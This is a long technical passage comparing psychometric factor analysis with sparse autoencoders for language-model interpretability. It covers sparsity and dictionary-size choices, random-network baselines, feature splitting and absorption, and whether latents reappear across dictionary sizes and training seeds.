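The six-factor model adds a factor to the five-factor model and also moves some traits between factors. A quick temper is part of neuroticism in the five-factor model but counts as low agreeableness in the six-factor model. Sentimentality moves from agreeableness to a factor called emotionality. So psychologists who disagree about the number of factors can also mean different things by "agreeableness".

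Choosing the number of factors with a numerical index still requires judgment. The index proposed by Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues can compare solutions with different numbers of factors, but the result depends on how heavily small loadings count against sparseness. A factor with 95% of its weight on one test scores only about 0.7 out of 1 on an older measure of sparseness. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues consider this too low, so they change the formula. They present their index as a way to choose a solution that suits the analyst's goals.

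### Choosing the size and sparsity of an SAE

Eight components always reproduce eight tests exactly, so there is a natural upper limit on the number of components. SAE dictionaries have no such limit in practice. If the number of active latents stays the same, a larger dictionary can copy a smaller one and use its extra latents to reduce the remaining error. The best possible reconstruction therefore keeps improving until every distinct activation vector can have a latent of its own, and such a dictionary would merely be a list of the data. (What happens to individual latents along the way is a separate question.)

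One way to decide when to stop adding latents is to count the bits needed to describe each input, an approach called minimum description length. Specifying which 40 of 49,152 latents are active takes about 464 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds about 40 bits, so the larger dictionary is better only if it saves more than that elsewhere. But *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that this method requires the SAEs being compared to have nearly equal reconstruction errors. It therefore cannot be used to choose L0, the average number of active latents per input, for a dictionary of a given size.

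Researchers have often treated L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several SAE designs and prefer the design with the lowest error at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this practice can favour the wrong dictionary.

For example, suppose features a and b have strength 1 and directions at right angles. Most inputs contain neither, and the rest are split equally between a alone, b alone and both. An SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. If it uses the true directions, it reconstructs a and b perfectly when they occur alone but misses one of them when they occur together. Its average squared error on inputs with at least one feature is 0.33. We can lower this by changing the direction for b to 0.53a + 0.85b and using that latent whenever b is present. The error is then 0 for a alone, 0.28 for b alone and 0.11 for both. The average is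 0.13, less than half the error with the true directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in training. Their artificial data had five features, with two active on average, and the first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started an SAE at this correct solution but set L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive amount of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents acquired a negative amount. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom occur together.

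They also tested 50 features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 at 11, the SAE recovered all the features. With L0 at 5, every latent mixed features, but the SAE's mean squared error was only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that used the true directions. With L0 at 18, the SAE also mixed features, though many latents were still correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training gave the right features, but starting too low and raising it did not fully undo the mixing.

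So allowing too few active latents seems to be worse than allowing too many, just as keeping too few factors is usually worse than keeping too many. But the parallel is loose, because the number of factors corresponds to the size of the dictionary, not to the number of active latents (L0).

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured mixing indirectly, using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. On the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept using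 only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse.

The figure of 200 is approximate. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity was lowest somewhere in a long, nearly flat stretch, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the elbow of the curve instead, as an analyst does with a scree plot. For another layer, the lowest point was near 200 for one type of SAE and between 250 and 300 for another. They also found signs that some latents were purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others were more mixed, so no single L0 may suit all latents. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The measure also cannot show that the network has a true number of active features, which the artificial data had by design.

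### SAEs trained on random networks

Parallel analysis compares real data with the patterns that would appear by chance in a limited sample. Sampling error hardly matters for SAEs, because researchers train them on hundreds of millions of activation vectors. But an SAE might find interpretable latents even in a network that has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random network:

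- the same models before any training, with their original starting weights
- models with all weights replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- models randomized in the same way except for the embeddings, the tables that link words (or pieces of words) to vectors at the input and output

As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent input.

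They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance.

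The likely reason is that each word has its own input vector, which a random network's weights always transform in the same way. An SAE can therefore find latents for single words, such as "trainers" and "small" in the random networks, and these latents are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each latent. In random networks, it was usually one or a few at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to more varied words. Some of these broader latents still had accurate descriptions.

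The null hypothesis here is that the text and the network's architecture produce the scores without any learning. Since the average score did not reliably separate trained from random networks, a high average is not evidence of learned features. This does not mean that the trained networks' latents are unlearned, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. The measure of word variety did differ between trained and random networks, so the average score's failure to separate them was due at least partly to the score itself.

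Other comparisons provide evidence in favour of SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap for their smallest models, though it narrowed as the models grew. In a 2024 study, SAEs found far more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts correspond to rare words, which a random network preserves. A chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the position of several pieces and need not be rare.

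### SAEs with random parts

Another approach is to keep the trained network and randomize part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked whether SAEs recover known features when the number of latents and the L0 match the data. Their artificial data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, so they gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

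When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, found 99.9%, so the features could be recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, the first three designs recovered 7 to 9% and the fourth 43%, almost all of them among the most common. The right dictionary size and the right L0 are therefore not enough to recover the features.

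Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that help determine when latents activate, but its thresholds can adjust. The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They added this last baseline because a normal SAE had reached 80% explained variance after 5% of its training, when most directions had barely moved, and finished at 86%.

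The table gives results for one SAE design with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

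Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE scored 0.90 on the interpretability of their latents, measured by descriptions as in the random-network experiment.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' table matches the fully trained SAE on every measure, so their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. They take the best baseline for each measure. In 30 comparisons across three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance every time, at probing with one latent 21 times and at causal editing 20 times.

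The editing scores should also be compared with about 0.5, which an edit that did nothing would score, because the score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. In the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly separate good SAEs from bad ones there.

The baselines can also still learn a lot. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should activate, and probing and descriptions depend only on that. A soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is a substantial match in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity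 of about 0.02.

The frozen encoder is therefore the strictest test of whether interpretable activation patterns require learning. About 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). This is a surprisingly large share for random patterns, but most of the latents scored well below a trained SAE's average of 0.90.

A defender of SAEs could reply that latents are meant to work in groups. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the baselines still come fairly close when probing with five latents. But the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which gives the defender some support. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

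### Testing latents one by one

Probing with one latent can also mislead because the researcher picks the best of 73,728 latents, and with so many candidates, some will predict almost any concept by luck. If 32,768 latents had nothing to do with a concept, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still select about 1,640 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each variable a fake copy. The fake copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other real variables as the originals do, but they contain no further information about the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from real and fake variables together. For each variable we calculate

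W = |weight of the real variable| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a real variable adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of values below −t therefore estimates how many of the values above t are false discoveries. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of W at or below −t) / (number of W at or above t) ≤ 0.1

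On average, at most a tenth of the selected variables should then be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar used an SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, he took the 512 with the highest average activation, and 129 of these passed the threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 fell at or below −0.158. The guarantee is only approximate here, because he drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, while SAE latents are often exactly zero.

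Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry genuine information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because the test measures only whether a latent adds to the prediction of sentiment once the other 511 latents are known. A good latent for French text would fail, and so might a good latent for praise if another latent carried the same information. A latent with a weak but real effect could also fall below the threshold.

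Passing the test is evidence that a latent's activation helps predict the label, but not that the network learned or uses the latent. So passing does not show that the latent is a unit of the network either. An SAE trained on a network with random weights could also pass, by having latents for the words "terrible" and "wonderful".

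## Whether latents split, combine or persist as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary usually reconstructs a network's activations better, but it does not necessarily contain the smaller one's latents. A small dictionary would be part of the full list of features if growth only added latents, but if growth also replaced some, each size would give a different description, with no obvious reason to prefer one. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities.

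### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. For example, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that one SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, while a larger SAE had three latents for different kinds of base64 text. Splitting does little harm if the narrow latents together cover everything the broad one did.

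Feature absorption is more troublesome. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *A is for Absorption* for cases where the broad latent survives but does not activate on some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent activates instead. The broad latent still looks right to anyone who reads only the texts that activate it.

The coloured shapes show how the sparsity penalty can cause both. Like the dictionaries with six and nine latents, dictionaries with seven and eight can reconstruct every input exactly. If the nine combinations are equally common, the average penalties are as follows.

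| Latents | Contents | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Three colours and three shapes | 2.00λ |
| 7 | The same six, plus "red circle" | 1.93λ |
| 8 | As with six, but "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle" replace "red" | 1.80λ |
| 9 | All nine combinations | 1.41λ |

With seven latents, the "red" latent does not activate for red circles, which is absorption. With eight, "red" has split into three latents, each combining red with one shape, so the same change can be both splitting and composition.

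However, representing combinations takes more latents than representing their parts. Ten colours and ten shapes make 20 basic units but 100 combinations, and adding ten sizes makes 30 units but 1,000 combinations. A small dictionary can't hold many combinations, so composition should become more common as dictionaries grow.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it stayed off for "short", and a latent for the word "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a simple classifier had learned. This was about a fifth of the first latent's similarity, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing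 only the part of it outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which increase with dictionary size and sparsity.

They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the latent for the specific one. But every feature had a strength of 1 whenever it was present. As with the coloured shapes, absorption would increase the error if the strengths varied independently.

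A family can also lose its members. An SAE may use a single latent for "fruit" and drop what distinguishes apples, bananas and pears. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too, although here the general latent wins, and calculates when it pays. Suppose k members of the family are present and each differs from the shared direction by a component of length α. Dropping these components adds kα² to the squared error but saves k − 1 active latents, at a cost of λ each. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

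λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5 and two members, the threshold is 0.5. With many members it approaches 0.25.

Such calculations describe the best solution, which training may not reach. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) predicts that SAEs reliably extract sparse, independent features but split or absorb those that form a hierarchy. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs with known nested features. None fully recovered the features or merged them as theory predicts, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

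### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. They used their eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum, so they could add one latent and measure how the error changed. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and adding the latent counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

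There were too many combinations to test them all, so latents were sorted by direction. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The suitable cut-off for Gemma was 0.4, so a latent with a highest similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these was active for the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE was about 0.3. When it was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

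The smaller dictionary was incomplete, and the larger ones probably were too, because the error kept falling with each doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304. But this is weak evidence against a canonical set, because if a network had a canonical set of 200,000 features, all of these dictionaries would miss some of them.

The reconstruction latents are a greater problem for the idea. Leask and colleagues linked latents with similar directions across a smaller and a larger SAE, then swapped each linked group as a whole, which almost always lowered the number of active latents. Some groups had one latent in the smaller SAE and several in the larger, as expected if latents split. But some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

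### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether such latents were compounds by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. This meta-SAE had 2,304 units, used about four of them per direction and explained 55% of the variance. It is the meta-SAE that split the Einstein latent, and it also broke a rugby latent into units for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

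A language model then received descriptions of the units active for one latent and had to pick that latent out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled ordinary latents from an SAE of similar size. Replacing each unit with the most similar ordinary latent made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which means that much of a large dictionary can be expressed using latents from a small one.

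That doesn't mean the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, which may include whatever is specific to him. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" fit Max Planck equally well. The full list also has units for astronomy and for words starting with E, which narrow the possibilities, but a network that can state facts about Einstein must somehow distinguish him from other people.

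The decomposition also works in reverse. "Red circle" is the sum of "red" and "circle", but "red" can be approximated by adding "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle". The sum contains three parts "red" and one part of each shape, so its cosine similarity to "red" is 0.87. It accounts for 75% of the squared length of the "red" direction, a better fit than the meta-SAE's average.

Peng and colleagues did this with real SAEs, describing the latents of small dictionaries as mixtures of latents from a large one. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was active for many uses of "transform". It decomposed into latents for the word itself, the *Transformers* franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. This decomposition is as easy to understand as the one for Einstein, but here the parts come from the large dictionary. So we can't tell which dictionary has the basic units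 by how easy a decomposition is to understand.

Even if a network treats Einstein as a single unit, it may be useful for his direction to be close to those of other scientists, because what the network has learned about scientists will then partly apply to him. To show that "scientist" is a working part of the Einstein feature, researchers would need evidence that later layers use the "scientist" component separately.

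Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent compound latents by training a meta-SAE alongside an SAE for GPT-2 Large and penalizing latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. In the best setting, latents occurred together 7.5% less, by a measure that adjusts for how common they are, and description scores rose by 7.6%, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. One latent for "too" separated into "excessively" and "also", which looks like a gain in atomicity. The heaviest penalty, however, made latents occur together more. Levinson attributes this to the penalty also pushing apart directions whose similarity reflected real structure in the data. He also thinks that Einstein may warrant a dedicated latent.

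### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to get closer to the atomic features. Their uniqueness theorem applies to dictionaries large enough to hold every atomic feature, and the recovery principle extends the argument to smaller ones.

Suppose we rank the atomic features by how often they occur, and let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all features after the first m. A dictionary with m directions then recovers every feature whose frequency p satisfies

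p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The reason is that a dictionary of the m most common features makes errors only when rarer ones occur. If those are rare enough in total, the best possible error is small, and a dictionary that missed a common feature could not come close to it.

The theorem assumes that activations are exact sparse sums, that the SAE allows the right number of active latents, and that training gets within a fixed factor of the lowest possible error. For any two features, each must also sometimes occur without the other. A further theorem covers parent and child features, such as "dog" and "poodle". The guarantee is weak. If feature frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m, so quadrupling the dictionary only doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs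 recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many latents in small SAEs should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the latents for features that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs should contain both parents and children, even if medium-sized ones have lost the parents.

They tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors. The number of active latents rose from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew.

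To test the first prediction, they matched each latent in a smaller SAE to at most one latent in each larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE. The table gives the percentage of persistent latents, first with the original settings and then with 128 active latents in the smaller SAE. The last column shows how many latents matched between two Gemini SAEs of the same size that differed only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

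| Latents in smaller SAE | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active | Gemini, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 91.8 |
| 4,096 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 63.6 | 87.0 |
| 32,768 | 48.5 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs persisted through five larger dictionaries. This is more impressive given that a second run at the same size, with a new seed, matched only 87% (seed column). At 32,768 latents, growth removed few Gemini latents beyond those that a new seed would have changed anyway. In the smallest dictionary, by contrast, 92% of latents reappeared with a new seed but only 59% persisted through growth.

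Persistence was mostly lower when the smaller SAE had 128 active latents. This control changed only the smaller SAE, and some of the larger ones still had 64 active latents. The comparison starting from 32,768 latents is the only one in which every SAE had 128 active latents, and about 40% of latents persisted there in both models.

Matching by direction can also hide a split. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or have identical activations but directions at right angles. If a latent splits into four equally strong parts that all keep its direction, each part has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues therefore also matched latents by the correlation between their activations.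 By this measure, 59.7% of latents persisted for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron in SAEs with 4,096 latents, so hidden splits of this kind cannot explain most of the persistence.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on which two collections were compared. With principal components instead of SAEs, most pairs had almost no matches and none had more than 15%. Principal components are a weak baseline, because components with similar variances can rotate into one another after a small change in the data. One of the five collections also contained all the texts in the other four, which may have raised the higher figures. Still, the most common latents were the most likely to match, as the theory predicts.

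Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction, about hierarchies, with spelling, places and living things. At every level from broad to narrow, single latents identified the categories best, on average, in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Words starting with "a" are an example of a parent that vanished and returned. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on words with three particular beginnings.

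| Latents in SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the words, and each latent's direction contained some of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues use pets as an example to explain this. An SAE with one latent for the whole family learns "pet". With two, it learns "pet dog" and "pet cat", and no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

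However, the three rows also differ in sparsity. The first two SAEs had 32 active latents and the last had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the parent no longer disappeared. The limit of 32 active latents may therefore explain the parent's disappearance better than dictionary size does.

### Whether the results conflict

The two groups of researchers used different models, matching rules and sparsity settings.

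| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One vector per word or piece of a word | One vector per text |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 at every size | 32, rising to 128 |
| Latents they tried to match | Those of the larger SAE | Those of the smaller SAE |
| Matching rule | Several latents may share a counterpart | Each latent needs its own partner |
| Cut-off | 0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma | 0.7 |

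Much of the apparent conflict comes from the third row. Suppose all 768 latents of a small SAE reappear in one with 1,536, together with 768 new ones. Peng and colleagues would correctly report 100% persistence, and Leask and colleagues would correctly report that half of the larger dictionary is novel. Under the recovery principle, the larger dictionary must contain novel latents, because a small dictionary has room only for the most common features.

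Leask and colleagues think that the latents that change as a dictionary grows become compounds, while Peng and colleagues think that growth breaks compounds up. Sparsity could explain the difference. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the number of latents grew 128-fold while the number active on each input hardly changed, which favours combinations. If inputs contain more than about 40 features, the recovery principle does not apply to those SAEs. To test this fairly, researchers could train a series of SAEs on GPT-2 with more active latents and repeat the meta-SAE analysis. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step.

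Too weak a sparsity penalty causes a different problem, because the SAE breaks single features into ever finer pieces as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counted features in small networks trained on a task with a known number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off with a moderate penalty but kept growing with a very weak one.

Peng and colleagues' results are also consistent with absorption. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is not enough to remove it. A good average score for recognising first letters does not contradict this, because a latent that misses "short" but catches almost every other word starting with S would still score well.

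A latent that persists as dictionaries grow isn't necessarily atomic. If atomic features exist, common ones should persist, but compounds might too. For example, a latent for Einstein could appear in every dictionary above a certain size because texts about him are common, whether or not the network represents him by combining simpler features.

### Several levels at once

Psychologists have long used broad and narrow factors in the same model. Suppose verbal, numerical and spatial tests each load 0.8 on their own factor, and any two of these factors correlate at 0.49. A psychologist can then factor-analyse the three correlations and explain them with a second-order factor that loads 0.7 on each ability, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This second-order factor serves as *g*, the general factor of intelligence.

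In 1957 Schmid and Leiman published a transformation that shows both levels side by side. It gives every test a loading on a general factor and another on a group factor, and all these factors are uncorrelated. A verbal test's general loading is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The part of verbal ability that is independent of *g* has variance 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so the test's loading on it is 0.8 × √0.51 = 0.57.

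| | Correlated abilities | General and group factors |
|---|---|---|
| Two verbal tests | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.56² + 0.57² = 0.64 |
| A verbal and a numerical test | 0.8 × 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.31 | 0.56² = 0.31 |

The two descriptions predict the same correlations, but "verbal ability" includes a share of general ability in the first and none in the second. "Pet dog" and "dog" differ in much the same way. Neither psychologist is wrong, as long as they don't compare their verbal scores as if they measured the same thing.

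Some claims about levels can still be wrong. In the Schmid-Leiman solution, the ratio between general and group loadings is the same for every test in a group, here 0.56 to 0.57. A bifactor model also has a general factor and group factors but lets the ratio vary between tests, so it can fit correlations that the Schmid-Leiman solution cannot. In *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025) call the Schmid-Leiman method flawed and likely to fail when the hierarchy is unknown. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the data determine which factors belong under which.

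Like a second-order factor analysis, a meta-SAE analyses the results of a first analysis. But it compares the latents' directions, while a psychologist compares how factors vary together across people. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these two kinds of similarity can differ completely. Peng and colleagues came closer to the psychologists' approach by searching their largest Gemini dictionary for latents that were usually active when a narrower latent was. They found 114,762 pairs of parent and child, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. These three latents coexist in one dictionary, so a broad latent does not have to disappear when narrower ones appear.

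A canonical set could therefore contain "music", "jazz" and "Coltrane" together, and an atom need not be narrow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, go further and define atomicity relative to a purpose. They call a unit atomic if an explanation uses it without dividing it further. They also require that units and concepts correspond one to one, with none left over, and that few units are active on any input. Whether a dictionary meets these conditions depends on the list of concepts, which the researcher must first fix at a stated level of detail. If the dictionary has too few latents for that list, some concepts are missing or share a latent, and if it has too many, some latents are duplicates or never activate.

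Their definition is useful for judging explanations, but under it the network alone does not determine the atoms. Latents can also still be poor under this definition. In hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. The ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries had thousands of latents. A percentage that counts every latent equally, such as the share that persists, gives these few very little weight.

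How broad a latent should be depends on the task. Someone who monitors a model for false statements needs a broad latent without gaps, while someone who wants to change one fact about Einstein needs a narrow one. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes. When they used single latents to classify texts in eight datasets, dictionary size affected accuracy differently from one dataset to the next.

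## Whether the same latents return in a new training run

A canonical set of features should reappear when an SAE is retrained on the same network and text with a different random seed. Researchers choose an SAE's size and sparsity for a reason, but the seed is arbitrary. If a latent disappears when only the seed changes, neither the network nor the text can be the cause.

### Pairing the latents of two runs

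Swapping two latents, along with their encoder weights and directions, does not change any reconstruction, so two runs that learned identical dictionaries would almost certainly list the latents in different orders. Researchers therefore have to pair the latents from the two runs before comparing them, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions.

Suppose two latents from one run have these similarities with two latents from another.

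| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If we pair each latent with its nearest neighbour, A and B both get latent 1, and nothing matches latent 2. A one-to-one assignment gives each latent its own partner and makes the total similarity as large as possible. Here it pairs A with 2 and B with 1, because their total is 1.65, compared with 1.00 for pairing A with 1 and B with 2. For thousands of latents, researchers find the best assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method.

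In real dictionaries, nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment give nearly the same results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that one-to-one assignment paired most latents with their nearest neighbour. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used nearest neighbours, and switching to one-to-one assignment left the set of matched latents about 98% the same.

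### Congruence and the cut-off of 0.7

For two directions a and b, the cosine similarity is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Psychometricians use the same formula to compare the loadings of a factor found in two samples of people. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948, but it is now called Tucker's congruence coefficient, after Ledyard Tucker, who popularised it. In psychometrics, a and b are two lists of loadings on the same tests, while for SAEs they are the entries of two latents' directions.

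Psychometricians and researchers who compare SAEs use different cut-offs. Psychometricians usually regard a congruence of 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity, and treat two factors as equal only at about 0.95 or above. SAE researchers commonly accept 0.7 as a match. A congruence of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, 0.85 to 32 degrees and 0.7 to 46 degrees. At 0.7, about half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Two latents that each match a third at 0.7 can therefore be at right angles to each other, whereas two that each match it at 0.95 must have a similarity of at least 0.8.

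The lower cut-off is easier to defend in a space with many dimensions. Two random lists of loadings on eight tests reach a similarity of 0.7 about 2% of the time. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a similarity of about 0.03, positive or negative. They reach 0.7 with a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is too small for a match to arise by chance even in a very large dictionary.

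However, neither loadings nor directions are random. Intelligence tests nearly all correlate positively, so the loadings on a general factor are all positive, which is enough to make two such factors look alike. Loadings of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) have a congruence of 0.88, which counts as fair similarity, although each factor loads most heavily on a different test.

Activation vectors can cause the same problem because their average is often far from zero. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activation vectors from Pythia-160M and compared the clusters' centres. Subtracting the overall average from the data reduced the average similarity between centres from 0.36 to 0.002. A method whose directions stay close to the overall average will therefore seem to give consistent results regardless of what it has learned. With centred data, a match at 0.7 rules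 out coincidence, but the two latents may still differ considerably.

### Orphans

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched latents between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

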